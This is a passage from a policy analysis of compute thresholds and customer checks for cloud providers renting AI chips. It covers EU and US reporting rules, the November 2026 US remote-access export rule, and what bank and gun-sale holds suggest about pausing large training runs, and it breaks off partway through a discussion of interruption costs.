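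The threshold may change. In April, Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) reported that tens of models were likely to pass 10^25 FLOP within months and that the Commission hadn't committed to an update. The Commission had listed in an internal note a review of the threshold among its priorities for the year, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). A low threshold does little harm when it triggers only a short notice, but it would do more harm as a trigger for enhanced checks, since customers can now reserve more than 10^25 FLOP through AWS's website.

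### Quarterly notices in the United States

The Commerce Department's proposal would have applied to American companies and individuals, and to anyone located in the United States. Under the Federal Register's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), they would have had to notify the department each quarter if they were doing either of two things, or planned to within six months:

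- conducting a training run of more than 10^26 operations;
- acquiring, developing or coming into possession of a computing cluster with a peak above 10^20 operations per second and a network faster than 300 gigabits per second.

The first depends on planned total compute, while the second depends on a cluster's capacity, whatever the owner plans to use it for. An American cloud provider that acquired a large enough cluster would therefore have had to report it, but the draft didn't explicitly require the provider to say who would rent it. The draft also didn't specify whether renting a whole cluster counts as coming into possession of it.

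The department would have replied to each notice with questions about the training, the security of the model and the results of safety tests. The company would have had 30 days to answer, and seven more for any follow-up questions. After reporting once, a company with nothing new to report would have had to confirm this for seven consecutive quarters.

With the six-month horizon, a developer that knows its start date six months in advance has to report the run at least three months before it begins. But the quarterly schedule can give no warning of runs that developers decide on quickly. Suppose a developer that already has 100,000 H100s decides on 16 April, the day after a deadline, to start a run of just over 10^26 FLOP on 20 April. The run would finish around 19 May, but the developer wouldn't have to report it until 15 July. The EU's two-week deadline would bring the notice forward to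 30 April, ten days after the run started. Requiring developers to report runs before starting them would be better than either rule.

The department estimated that at most 15 companies exceeded its thresholds and that complying would take a total of 5,000 hours a year. The comment period closed on 11 October 2024, and the department hadn't issued a final rule by January 2025, when Executive Order 14110, which contained the instruction behind the proposal, was revoked. The department had also relied on the Defense Production Act, which lets the government collect information from industry, and had used it for a mandatory survey of AI developers in January 2024. It could therefore have kept collecting information without the order, but the quarterly notices don't appear to have taken effect.

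### Asking customers for their plans

A cloud provider could ask a similar question when a customer reserves a large cluster. The customer would state the compute of its largest planned training run, the expected dates, and how it would use the remaining capacity. The provider could use the contract to calculate the maximum compute the cluster could perform, and ask about any large difference between that figure and the customer's stated plans. If the customer planned a run above the threshold, the provider would start the enhanced check before giving it access.

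Developers may not want to share these plans with Amazon, Google or Microsoft, which train their own models. But the provider already knows the size and dates of the order, so the statement would mainly add the order's purpose. The provider could keep that information from staff who work on competing models.

A customer's plans can also change. Suppose a company says it will use 7 × 10^25 FLOP and reserves 16,000 H100s for 128 days, then decides to train up to 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP. It needs the chips for another 91 days, so the provider can ask for a new statement when the company requests an extension. If the company had reserved extra time from the start, the meter would show it passing its stated total on day 128, 55 days before it reached 10^26 FLOP. On 100,000 H100s, it would pass its stated total only nine days before reaching 10^26 FLOP, too late for even a ten-day check. For clusters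 that large, the provider should run the enhanced check whenever the contract provides enough compute, unless it has good evidence that the customer isn't training a large model.

The provider also has to allow for estimation errors. With the Commission's 30% margin, a customer that estimates 8 × 10^25 FLOP in good faith could end up using 1.04 × 10^26. Starting the check at about 7.7 × 10^25 would cover this.

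Failed runs create the opposite problem, because they can push metered compute above the plan when the customer has done nothing wrong. If the company abandons a 10^26 FLOP run after 40 days and starts again, it has already used 2.2 × 10^25 FLOP and will finish with a metered total of 1.22 × 10^26 FLOP. The provider should therefore ask for an explanation before it considers interrupting service. If the company gives up on the model altogether, the check will have been unnecessary, but it won't have delayed any training.

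Total chip-hours do little to help a provider detect when a customer repurposes its cluster. A company might reserve 16,000 chips for a year to answer users' questions, then switch to training after 60 days without changing its bill. The provider would have to notice the change in network traffic and chip activity, or require the customer to report it in advance. If the provider noticed after a week, a 10^26 FLOP run would have 176 days left on this cluster, but only 22 days on a cluster of 100,000 H100s.

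Customers who lie about their plans are the hardest case. A customer who understates the size of a run risks being caught, because the contract shows what the cluster can do. Claiming that a training cluster is for inference is less risky, especially if the customer can disguise its workload. *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, published by the Commission's Joint Research Centre, treats verifying both declared and undeclared training runs as an open challenge. A cloud provider is better placed than the Commission to do this, because it can compare the customer's claims with its own measurements.

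A written statement would also make it easier for the provider to act when a customer's compute use doesn't match its stated plan. If the contract made a false statement grounds for suspension, the provider could stop a concealed training run without proving that the model was dangerous. The statement should cover the whole run, including any chips the customer rents elsewhere, so that an honest developer splitting a run between two providers would tell both its full size. A dishonest developer could still give each provider a plan that matched the compute that provider measured, and the providers would have to compare records to detect this.

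## The US remote-access rule of November 2026: a threshold on computing power supplied

On 19 November 2026, the US Commerce Department brought into force a rule with a simpler test than the planned compute of a training run. Anyone who uses advanced American chips abroad to supply computing power equivalent to more than about 760 H100s to companies from China, or from other countries under a US arms embargo, now needs a licence. The limit applies whether or not the customer trains anything.

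### Renting was not exporting

US export controls apply when someone sends a controlled item abroad, moves it between foreign countries or transfers it within one. Renting out time on a chip counted as none of these. According to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, by the law firm Wiley, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security advised in 2009 that supplying computing capacity through the cloud was outside the export regulations, and reaffirmed that view in 2014. A Chinese company that couldn't buy a B200 chip could therefore rent one in another country, from an operator that had bought it legally.

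Several companies did this on a large scale. In December 2025, Tencent agreed to pay a Japanese cloud provider $1.2 billion for access to 15,000 Nvidia B200 chips, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), a think tank. INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up, was using about 2,300 chips from the same Blackwell family through a data centre in Indonesia. Alibaba and ByteDance were training language models in other Southeast Asian data centres.

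The department had already tried to restrict remote access through the buyers of chips. A January 2026 rule on chip exports to China (Federal Register, 2026) required recipients, as a condition of export, to run rigorous KYC checks to prevent unauthorised remote access. But that condition applied only to chips exported under the rule.

### What needs a licence

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) adds section 744.24 to the export regulations. Under this rule, anyone exporting, re-exporting or transferring advanced chips needs a licence if they have "knowledge" that the chips are going to a data centre that will provide a "significant volume of computing power" to certain companies. It covers companies that are headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo. More than 20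 countries are under such an embargo, including China, Iran and North Korea, according to CyberScoop's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026).

A "significant" volume means more than 12,000,000 aggregate TPP, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). TPP, or total processing performance, is the export-control measure of a chip's computing power. The rule covers both direct and indirect access, so an operator can't avoid it by renting to a reseller that it knows will serve a Chinese company.

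Operators don't need a licence under this section for commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose what to show people on shopping sites and social media. The bureau doesn't think these pose the same threat.

The rule leaves out two large groups of customers. The test depends on where the customer is headquartered, so a French company could rent 100,000 chips without triggering section 744.24. The bureau also describes the restriction as applying to overseas data centres. An American provider that keeps its chips in the United States isn't exporting them, so a Chinese company can apparently still rent them. Congress has been considering the Remote Access Security Act, which would bring some foreign access to computing in the United States under export controls, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape*.

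### Why this is a capacity trigger

TPP measures how fast chips can work, and the threshold applies to the computing power that a data centre provides. An operator that gives a Chinese customer remote access to 1,000 H100s needs a licence before the customer runs anything, even if the chips then sit idle. The length of the rental doesn't affect the calculation.

The operator can do the calculation before signing a contract if it knows how many chips of each type the customer will get and who ultimately owns the customer. The 2024 proposed rule used the same legal standard of "knowledge", but applied it to whether a customer might train a large model. Operators know how many chips they are supplying, so their frequent objection that they can't know what customers run hardly applies to the 2026 rule.

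Finding the ultimate parent is harder, and the bureau expects "robust due diligence" on direct and indirect ownership. This due diligence is a large part of an enhanced check. The rest of the check covers purpose and intended workload. Both matter for the recommender exemption and presumably also for licence applications, which the bureau reviews case by case.

### From TPP to chips

To get a chip's TPP, multiply its peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each operation. For the H100 in 16-bit arithmetic:

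989 × 16 = 15,824 TPP

12,000,000 ÷ 15,824 ≈ 758 chips

At eight chips per machine, an operator passes the threshold with its 95th machine. A B200 performs about 2,250 trillion operations per second, which comes to 36,000 TPP. The threshold is then about 333 chips, and the operator passes it with its 42nd machine.

Multiplying by the number of bits avoids the ambiguity about precision in California's SB 1047. An H100 can do twice as many 8-bit operations per second as 16-bit ones, but each has half as many bits, so its TPP is almost the same at either precision.

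The table compares the threshold with some of the clusters discussed so far, assuming that all of INF Tech's chips are B200s and that every cluster trains in 16-bit arithmetic at 40% utilization.

| Cluster | TPP | Multiple of the threshold | Time to reach 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| One AWS block, 512 H100s | 8.1 million | 0.7 | 15.6 years |
| Exactly at the threshold | 12 million | 1 | 10.6 years |
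| One AWS block, 512 B200s | 18.4 million | 1.5 | 6.9 years |
| INF Tech, 2,300 chips | 83 million | 6.9 | 559 days |
| The company with 16,000 H100s | 253 million | 21 | 183 days |
| Tencent, 15,000 B200s | 540 million | 45 | 86 days |

A cluster at the threshold has a peak of 7.5 × 10^17 FLOP per second in 16-bit arithmetic, and performs about 3 × 10^17 at 40% utilization. At that rate, it would take 39 days to reach 10^24 FLOP and just over a year to reach 10^25, the EU's threshold. Training in 8-bit arithmetic would halve these times if utilization didn't fall, but 10^26 FLOP would still take more than five years.

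A customer can reserve 512 B200s through AWS's website without negotiating. If the customer is Chinese and the chips are abroad, that one purchase exceeds the threshold. A provider therefore can't leave checks against the threshold to the staff who negotiate its largest contracts.

### Why the limit is so low

A threshold of 12,000,000 TPP seems low for a rule meant only to find frontier training runs. The previous administration's AI Diffusion Rule, which the new rule formally rescinds, had a threshold of 253,000,000 TPP, which is 21 times as high and equivalent to almost exactly 16,000 H100s. Above that threshold, a buyer in certain transactions had to send the bureau a certificate before the first shipment, according to the law firm Hogan Lovells.

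But the bureau has a broader aim. It calls the rule "a logical extension of existing controls", under which companies based in China already need a licence to acquire advanced chips anywhere in the world, even if they buy only ten. The rule is fairly generous by comparison, since it lets a Chinese company rent more than 700 H100s without a licence. The threshold mainly exempts small customers from an otherwise general restriction.

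The bureau also wants to limit the "training or running" of advanced models. It lists weapons development, cyber-espionage, cyberattacks, the theft of algorithms and disinformation as possible uses. Running a finished model, or fine-tuning one that somebody else has released, generally takes far fewer chips than training a model from scratch, so a threshold of 10^26 FLOP would miss most of this activity.

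A low limit also makes it harder to split a large order. A Chinese company would need to rent from at least 22 data centres, each supplying no more than 758 chips, to gather 16,000 H100s without a licence. Training one model across 22 sites is possible in principle, but much less efficient than using a single cluster.

The rule also applies to many customers who are not training anything dangerous. INF Tech was reportedly building systems for finance and science. A provider would also need a licence to supply a Chinese bank with 400 B200s for answering customers' questions. Such broad coverage is easier to justify when the government has already decided to restrict companies from particular countries. If a rule required an enhanced check on every cloud customer with 760 H100s, whatever its nationality, providers would spend most of their checking time on companies with no prospect of training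 a frontier model.

### What an operator has to add up

According to Morrison Foerster, the "aggregate" threshold applies to a single data centre or to several "linked" ones. Data centres are linked if they share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole.

It is less clear whether an operator has to add together the compute it supplies to different customers. The bureau's introduction to the rule refers to computing power supplied to "an entity", which suggests a separate limit for each company. Morrison Foerster describes the limit as applying to compute supplied to "companies", and advises operators with several sites to consider separating the machines that serve Chinese customers from the rest. Suppose ten unrelated Chinese companies each rent 80 H100s in the same data centre. None comes close to the limit alone, but together they exceed it, so the operator would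 need a licence only if it had to combine them.

The second reading would prevent a company from dividing its order among ten subsidiaries or front companies. It would also require the operator to find out who owns every customer, even one renting a single machine, because any customer could push the total over the limit. The bureau should settle which reading applies, because that determines how many customers an operator must investigate.

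The opposite problem arises when one customer uses several data centres that aren't linked. An operator with two independent sites could apparently rent 750 H100s at each to the same Chinese company. The company could then try to connect the sites itself and use them for one training run. It is unclear whether that would make the data centres "linked", and if they belonged to different operators, neither operator might know that the customer had connected them.

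The recommender exemption brings back the problem of customers who repurpose a cluster. ByteDance, which owns TikTok, has an obvious use for recommender systems and has also trained language models abroad. A company like this could rent chips for recommendations and then use some of them to train language models without changing its contract.

### When the operator needs the licence

Export licences authorise a transaction in advance, so the timing depends on what counts as the transaction.

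A supplier that knows a data centre will serve Chinese companies above the threshold has to get a licence before shipping new chips to it. Shipment would usually come weeks or months before the customer could start training, because the operator still has to install and connect the machines.

Morrison Foerster notes that the test is what the supplier knows at the time of the transaction. The supplier doesn't need a licence under this section if it reasonably believes the chips will serve only local companies. As under the 2024 proposal, deliberately ignoring warning signs wouldn't protect the supplier.

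If a data centre starts providing a significant volume of compute to Chinese customers after the original export, the rule treats the change of use as a new transaction. The owner, operator or other party making the transfer must then obtain a licence, even if it had no part in the original purchase.

Suppose a Japanese operator buys 2,000 H100s in January 2027 for local customers. In June, it rents 700 of them to a Chinese company. This comes to about 11.1 million TPP, so the operator doesn't need a licence. In September, the company asks for another 100 chips, which would bring the total to 12.7 million. The operator has to get a licence before supplying them, although all 2,000 chips have been in the same building since January.

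For new business, the rule combines a hold with a cap. The operator can supply up to 12,000,000 TPP without government approval, but must withhold anything above that until the government decides. During a 30-day wait, the customer could perform at most about 8 × 10^23 FLOP at 40% utilization, which is less than 1% of a 10^26 FLOP run. An unlicensed customer would still have a useful cluster under the cap.

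### The 90 days for existing services

Operators that already served Chinese companies above the threshold couldn't have applied in advance. To continue, they must obtain a licence within 90 days of 19 November 2026, by 17 February 2027, "or face future export restrictions".

That wording lets operators continue the service while they prepare an application during the 90 days and while the bureau considers it. The 90 days apply only to services that existed before the rule was published. An operator that wanted to add chips for the same customer in December would presumably need a licence for them first.

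The 90 days also do not apply to pending chip sales in general, though CyberScoop reported that they did. Morrison Foerster describes a separate 30-day clause for certain shipments already on their way.

The position after 17 February is less certain. An operator must "obtain" a licence by then, so on the plain wording, an application still pending on day 90 doesn't meet the condition, however early the operator filed it. If the bureau takes ten weeks to decide, an operator has less than three weeks to collect its customers' ownership documents and apply. A backlog at the bureau could make an operator miss the deadline even if it did everything on time.

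The consequence of missing the deadline is also open to interpretation. AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026), a summary of an analysis by the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, describes the operator's choice as getting a licence or cutting off access. But "future export restrictions" most naturally means that the government would limit the operator's later purchases. On that reading, an operator could keep serving its customer after the deadline and risk losing its supply of new chips. Few operators would take that risk, since they need replacements and upgrades, but they would have more choice than under an order to shut down.

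In May 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) reminded exporters that they needed licences for advanced chips meant for companies based in China. It added that legitimate data centre operators who were otherwise following the regulations didn't have to stop using advanced chips. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS clarifies export licensing requirement for advanced computing items* reports that this allowance also covered storage, disposal and servicing. It is unclear whether an operator could rely on it while its application was pending. The November rule is newer and sets a specific deadline for this kind of service, so a cautious operator would follow that rule.

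Ninety days is long enough for a frontier-scale training run. A customer with 15,000 B200s, the number in Tencent's deal, could perform 1.05 × 10^26 FLOP in that period at 40% utilization. If it started on 19 November, it could complete such a run four days before the deadline. The government may accept this because the customer could have done the same before the rule, and because an immediate cutoff would have stopped legitimate services without warning. A cap on the computing power existing customers could use for training during the 90 days would have reduced the risk, but operators would have had to monitor workloads to enforce it.

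### The legal objection

The government says it is closing a gap between the rules for renting chips and the rules for buying them. In its press release *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Bureau of Industry and Security says the aim is to stop companies from getting around existing restrictions through data centres in third countries. ("Super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI.) The rule followed scrutiny of Megaspeed, a Singapore data centre company suspected of selling Chinese companies remote access to American chips, according to McQue's *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* (2026).

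Critics had questioned the rule's legal basis before it appeared. The technology site Gear Live wrote that the bureau regulates the movement of goods, and a remote login isn't a shipment. In January 2026 the House of Representatives voted 369 to 22 for the Remote Access Security Act, which would give the bureau explicit authority over remote access, but the Senate had not voted on it by the summer.

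The department responded by regulating the chips instead of remote access to them. This is why Wiley concludes that the rule narrows the bureau's old position without fully overturning it. The approach works well for new chips, because somebody has to ship them. It is harder to justify for installed chips, where the government has to treat a new rental contract as a transfer. It is weakest for services that were already running on 19 November, because neither the chips nor their use has changed. That may be why the bureau threatens those operators with restrictions on future exports.

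The bureau also makes claims, which Morrison Foerster calls "significant but contestable", about whether some earlier arrangements of this kind were legal. These claims could discourage operators from applying for a licence, because an applicant has to describe its existing service to the agency that might consider it a past violation.

### Objections to the process and the cost

The department issued the 132-page rule without first asking for comments, using a procedure that agencies often reserve for emergencies. It also took the unusual step of announcing that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written it. "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS," a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations told Stan (2026), in *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*.

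A more serious complaint is that restrictions like these may do more harm than good. A week before the rule, Patel, Doug and colleagues (2026) supported some limits on China in SemiAnalysis's *Nvidia and the World Without Jensen*, but warned that "poorly shaped ones are damaging to US interests". After the rule, SemiAnalysis counted $12.58 billion of AI cloud business that customers or suppliers had delayed or cancelled. AIAIAI.FYI adds that Nvidia reportedly told partners to stop shipping AI servers to four Southeast Asian countries and that banks paused related loans.

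The remote-access threshold explains only part of this. The same rule requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, whoever the data centre's customers are, unless the company receiving them has its headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States. That requirement probably explains more of the halted shipments than the threshold does. A delayed order may also go ahead once the operator gets its licence, so the $12.58 billion is better evidence of uncertainty than of lost business.

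The rule may also move Chinese training without preventing it. SemiAnalysis expects Chinese developers to train more at home and use foreign data centres to run their models. They have chips for training at home. Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026), in *No Red Flags*, estimate that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts of power have ended up in China. A licence for cloud services abroad doesn't affect those chips. The rule does make large foreign clusters harder to get, and a developer that has to rely on smuggled chips can't order 15,000 at once from a website or a sales team.

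The department is taking comments until 19 January 2027, and Morrison Foerster suggests that companies comment on the threshold and the method of adding up data centres. The deadline for existing services comes 29 days later. If the department wants to avoid cutting off operators who applied on time, it should act in those four weeks to let them continue, perhaps at their current level, until it decides on their applications.

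## Banks and gun dealers: what happens while a check is unfinished

Banks and gun dealers already have rules for what customers may do before a check is complete. A new bank customer can sometimes use an account within limits. A British bank that finds a payment suspicious must stop it and ask the authorities whether it can go ahead. An American gun dealer may complete a sale if the FBI hasn't answered within three business days. Cloud providers could borrow from these rules, but a mistake is harder to undo once a customer has trained a model.

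### Limited service for new bank customers

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body, sets the standards against money laundering that most countries write into their laws. Under its Recommendation 10, banks should verify a customer's identity before or while they take the customer on. Countries may let a bank finish verification later if finishing it first would interrupt normal business, the bank manages the risk of money laundering, and it finishes as soon as reasonably practicable. FATF's interpretive note gives securities trading as an example, because a customer may need to trade immediately at the current price.

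Under the note, the bank should also set conditions while the check is unfinished, such as limits on the number, type or amount of transactions, and monitor large or complex transactions that look unusual for that kind of customer. These limits are a cap, and the 2024 proposal for American cloud providers included similar provisions. A bank that can't complete the check should end the relationship and consider reporting the customer.

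A cap works even better for compute than for money, because a cloud provider can calculate the most training that a given number of chips could perform, while a bank can't tell how much harm someone could do with a small payment. At 40% utilization, 500 H100s would complete about 0.5% of a 10^26 FLOP run in 30 days, and only about 3% if the check took six months.

The reason for allowing late verification applies less well to cloud computing. A securities customer who has to wait may lose money as the price moves, but a cloud provider can usually verify a large customer while the customer waits for its cluster. The exception is a customer who reserves chips through a website and expects them within hours.

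The Central Bank of Bahrain's *Timing of Verification* lets banks receive money from remote customers before verification is complete, but bars them from paying any out until then. A cloud provider could similarly let an unverified customer train a model but not download it.

That would be hard to enforce. A model with 400 billion parameters takes up about 800 gigabytes at 16 bits per parameter. A customer could encrypt it so that the provider couldn't tell what it was, then send it out over 30 days at 0.3 megabytes per second, about the speed of a streamed video. The customer could also use the model on the provider's machines without downloading it. Limiting the number of chips is simpler and more reliable.

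### Suspicious payments in Britain

British banks follow a stricter procedure when they suspect that a payment involves the proceeds of crime, because making the payment could itself be a money-laundering offence. The bank can describe the payment to the UK Financial Intelligence Unit, part of the National Crime Agency (NCA), and ask for a "defence against money laundering", or DAML. If it gets one, prosecutors can't charge it with money laundering for making that payment. Solicitors, casinos and estate agents use the same procedure. Banks made slightly less than half of the 57,666 requests in the year to March 2025, according to the National Crime Agency's *SARs Annual Report Annexes*. (A SAR is a suspicious activity report.)

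The National Crime Agency's *Understanding DAMLs and DATFs* (2025) sets out the timetable. The unit has seven full working days to respond, starting on the first working day after the request, and the bank mustn't make the payment while it waits. If the unit doesn't answer in that time, the bank has its defence and can go ahead. If the unit refuses, a moratorium of 31 calendar days begins, which gives the police time to act against the money. A court can extend the moratorium by 31 days at a time, up to 186 days, according to Clifford Chance's *NCA Annual Report Highlights* (2025).

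If a bank makes a request on a Monday and the unit refuses on the last possible day, the bank would have to hold the payment for about 40 days, even without an extension. A customer with 100,000 H100s could complete a 10^26 FLOP run in 29 days.

The National Crime Agency's *SARs Annual Report 2024* shows how often the unit refuses and what happens next:

| | Year to March 2023 | Year to March 2024 |
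|---|---|---|
| Requests | 74,431 | 57,081 |
| Expressly granted | 12,530 | 10,419 |
| Refused | 1,995 | 2,881 |
| Refused at first, then granted | 72 | 906 |
| Refused, with action against the money | 1,659 | 1,797 |

In the second year, the unit refused about 5% of requests. Only about 3% of requests led to a refusal followed by action such as freezing or seizing the money. Most of the other payments probably went ahead after a wait of up to seven working days.

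Authorities still used the procedure to deny suspects £382.6 million in the year to March 2025, up from £240.1 million the year before, according to the Insolvency Practitioners Association's *UKFIU SARs Annual Report 2024-25 and updated SARs guidance* (2026). One request accounted for more than £103 million of this, according to The Paypers' *UK authorities freeze GBP 383 mln in suspected criminal funds*, but the total would have risen by about 16% without it.

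An enhanced check on large cloud customers would probably catch a smaller share of those checked. British banks make these requests only when they already suspect something, while a capacity trigger would apply to every customer above a certain size, most of them ordinary companies. Holding up every large customer for a long time would be much harder to justify than holding up a few suspicious ones.

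### Keeping holds few and short

Britain has reduced the number of holds by exempting small amounts. A bank can operate an account without asking permission if the suspect money is below a threshold, which the government raised from £250 to £1,000 in January 2023. Requests fell by 23% in the year to March 2024, and the National Crime Agency thinks the higher threshold probably contributed. It saw no marked effect on the value of assets denied to suspects, and refusals rose by 44%. The threshold is now £3,000.

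This gives some support to a rule that exempts small cloud customers. It is weaker evidence about where to set the threshold, because a criminal can do only limited harm with a £900 payment, while a model trained just below a compute threshold may be almost as capable as one trained just above it.

The UK government (2023) also assessed other proposed changes to the procedure, meant to reduce delays. It estimated that they would bring businesses and the intelligence unit £267.5 million in benefits over ten years. The range was wide, from £115.5 million to £630.9 million, mainly because nobody knew how many requests to expect.

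One exemption lets a bank set aside the suspect amount and give the customer access to the rest of the account. The bank still has to report its suspicion, but doesn't have to ask for a defence before handling the remaining money. A cloud provider could similarly leave a customer's existing machines running and withhold only the new ones. This would protect a company that was serving users on 500 chips when it ordered another 16,000. Withholding the new machines would do little good if the existing ones were already enough for a large training run.

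The National Crime Agency also requires requests to be specific. It won't consider a request to "maintain a business relationship", or one that covers two alternative payments. The business has to give the payment's value, date and destination, and the agency generally won't approve a series of payments lasting more than 12 months. Approval of a cloud customer should be just as specific. The provider could approve the use of up to 16,000 H100s for a stated purpose until the end of the year, and check again if the customer wanted more chips or faster ones.

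Customers in serious difficulty can get a faster decision. If a company says it will collapse unless it can pay its staff, the bank can tell the unit which payments are urgent and show that the company has made similar ones before. The unit will then speed up its review, but it may still refuse. A cloud rule would need a similar procedure, with similar evidence, for a customer whose service was about to fail.

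Holds can expand even with these protections. The unit later reversed 906 of its refusals from the second year, almost a third of that year's total, up from 72 the year before. The National Crime Agency says this is mainly because the police are making more use of the first 31 days to investigate. Some customers presumably waited for investigations that found nothing.

Extensions beyond 31 days are much rarer, probably because the police have to persuade a court. They doubled to 151 in the year to March 2025, according to The Paypers, but that is still few compared with more than 57,000 requests. A cloud rule could likewise let officials get a short hold easily but require them to justify a longer one to someone independent.

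Staffing also matters. The unit's average decision time fell from 3.11 days to 2.8, according to AAT Comment's *Suspicious Activity Reports (SARs) annual report* (2026). The Paypers links the wider increase in enforcement to a levy on regulated businesses that paid for nearly 400 additional staff across law enforcement. A government that wants to hold cloud orders for review should expect to pay for reviewers or charge the industry for them.

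The biggest difference from banking is that a cloud provider may hold only one of several copies of the model after training, whereas a bank still has the money while a payment is on hold. The bank can later release the money to the customer or surrender it under a court order. The NCA only considers requests where the business controls whether the payment goes ahead. A cloud provider has the same control over a training run before it starts, because the chips are in its data centre.

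### How a hold can alert a suspect

In Britain, a bank employee who tells a customer about a suspicious activity report can commit a crime called "tipping off" if the disclosure is likely to damage an investigation. A suspect who learns of a report may move money out of other accounts, destroy records or warn accomplices.

The hold itself can make a customer suspect a check. A customer whose payment normally takes seconds will notice if it hasn't arrived after three days, and will call the bank to ask why. The employee who answers can't give the real reason, and the National Crime Agency declines to suggest what to say instead. A quick decision helps because customers can attribute a short delay to a technical fault or a routine review, but they are unlikely to believe either explanation after several weeks.

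Secrecy ends altogether if the police ask a court to extend a moratorium. They have to tell the customer at least two business days before the hearing, so that the customer can argue against the extension. This is fair to an innocent customer, who may have gone more than a month without the money, but it also alerts a guilty one to the investigation.

Questions can alert a suspect, just as delays can. FATF therefore lets a bank stop its identity check if it reasonably believes that continuing would tip off the customer, as long as the bank reports its suspicion.

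A cloud provider can avoid most of this problem by checking every large customer before service begins. If everyone who orders more than a certain number of chips has to provide ownership documents and wait ten days, none of them can infer from the wait that the provider is suspicious. The provider should still avoid explaining why one customer's check is taking longer than another's.

A hold in the middle of a training run reveals much more to the customer. If only suspicious customers lose access, a customer whose 16,000 chips suddenly stop will guess why. It may already have saved a checkpoint elsewhere and could continue the run with another provider. A warning that the provider will suspend service next week would be worse, because the customer would have time to copy everything.

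Providers therefore need a way to report a suspicion without immediately stopping service. An authority could then let the run continue while it investigated, or have the provider cut off access and preserve the data on its machines at the same time. Letting the run continue is reasonable when the model is months from completion, but a poor choice when only a few days are left.

### Gun sales in the United States

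The Brady Act requires licensed gun dealers to request a background check before selling a gun to most buyers. The dealer contacts the FBI, or in some states a state agency, which searches for criminal convictions and other facts that would make the sale illegal. The system processed 25.05 million checks in 2025, according to Beautiful Public Data's *U.S. Firearm Background Checks Declined for Fifth Straight Year in 2025* (2026). Many of these were for permits rather than sales. A trade body's adjusted count is 14.6 million, according to The Shooting Wire's *NSSF Adjusted NICS Background Checks for December Q4 and Annual 2025* (2026).

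The FBI answers about nine in ten of its own checks immediately and delays the rest, usually because a record is incomplete. A common example is an arrest record that doesn't show whether the person was convicted. Federal law then prevents the dealer from handing over the gun for three business days. If the FBI still hasn't answered, which happens in roughly 3% of its checks, the dealer may complete the sale but doesn't have to. Walmart, for example, has long waited for explicit approval.

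The FBI continues working on the check after the three days. If it then finds that the dealer sold a gun to someone who wasn't allowed to have one, it asks the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives (ATF) to retrieve the gun. The FBI referred 2,989 such sales to the ATF in 2019 and 5,807 in 2020, when gun sales surged. The true number of these sales may be higher, because the FBI deletes checks that it can't resolve within about three months.

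These sales are a very small fraction of the total, but a single one can be disastrous. In April 2015, Dylann Roof tried to buy a pistol in South Carolina. The FBI delayed the sale because of a drug arrest, but its examiner didn't find the police report that would have led to a refusal. The dealer completed the sale once the three days had passed. Two months later, Roof murdered nine people at a church in Charleston.

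In 2022, Congress lengthened the period for buyers under 21. For these buyers, the FBI also contacts state and local authorities about juvenile and mental health records, which can be slow to obtain. If the FBI finds within three business days that it has reason to investigate a possibly disqualifying juvenile record, the dealer has to wait up to ten business days from the original request. If there is still no answer by then, the dealer may sell the gun.

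A cloud rule could use the same two-stage approach. Most customers would get an answer within a few days, and the provider would have more time if it found a specific problem, such as an owner it couldn't identify. Ten business days would probably be too short for a customer with a complicated ownership structure.

According to The Shooting Wire, 28 states issue at least one kind of permit that lets repeat gun buyers purchase from a dealer without a new federal check, because they were checked when they got the permit. A cloud provider could similarly approve a customer for a maximum number of chips. The customer could then reserve capacity at short notice, and the provider would check again only when the approval expired, the customer wanted more chips, or the customer's ownership changed.

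### When time runs out

A deadline protects buyers from an agency that never answers. It works reasonably well for guns partly because the buyer has little influence over how quickly the FBI finds an old court record. A cloud customer has much more influence over its check, because the provider needs documents from the customer to trace the customer's owners. If service started automatically after three business days, a customer with something to hide could get access before the check was finished by sending the documents late.

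The British procedure handles this better. If a business leaves out essential information or doesn't answer a follow-up question, the National Crime Agency can close the request, and the seven working days start again when the business resubmits it. A cloud rule could start the time limit only once the customer has supplied everything on a published list. The list would have to be short and fixed, or a provider could extend the hold indefinitely by repeatedly asking for more documents.

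The default should also depend on what the customer could do with the chips. Britain treats terrorist financing more strictly than money laundering. If the unit refuses a request involving suspected terrorist property, the refusal doesn't expire after 31 days, and the bank can't proceed unless the unit reverses its decision. The National Crime Agency received 406 of these requests in the year to March 2024 and refused 51, so the stricter rule affects very few people.

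For a customer who wants 1,000 H100s, starting service after a missed deadline is a tolerable risk. The customer would need eight years to reach 10^26 FLOP, so the provider could finish the check and cut off access long before then. For 100,000 H100s, the provider should keep the hold, or a low cap, until it has an answer. The ATF can sometimes find a buyer and take the gun back, but a provider that deletes a model from its own machines can't know whether the customer has kept another copy.

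## What it costs to interrupt a legitimate training job

A hold costs an honest customer little if it ends before the customer's chips are ready. Stopping a running job costs far more, mainly because somebody has to pay for thousands of idle chips. The stop and restart add fairly little to that cost, because hardware faults already halt the largest training jobs several times a day and developers have learned to recover quickly.

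### What happens when the chips stop

In a large training job, the chips divide the work and combine their results at every step, so if one chip stops, the others have to wait. Developers therefore save a checkpoint at regular intervals so they can resume from the last saved copy after a failure.

Suppose a provider cuts off our company with 16,000 H100s halfway through its run:

1. The company loses the work it has done since its last checkpoint. If it saves every 30 minutes, it loses 15 minutes of work on average.
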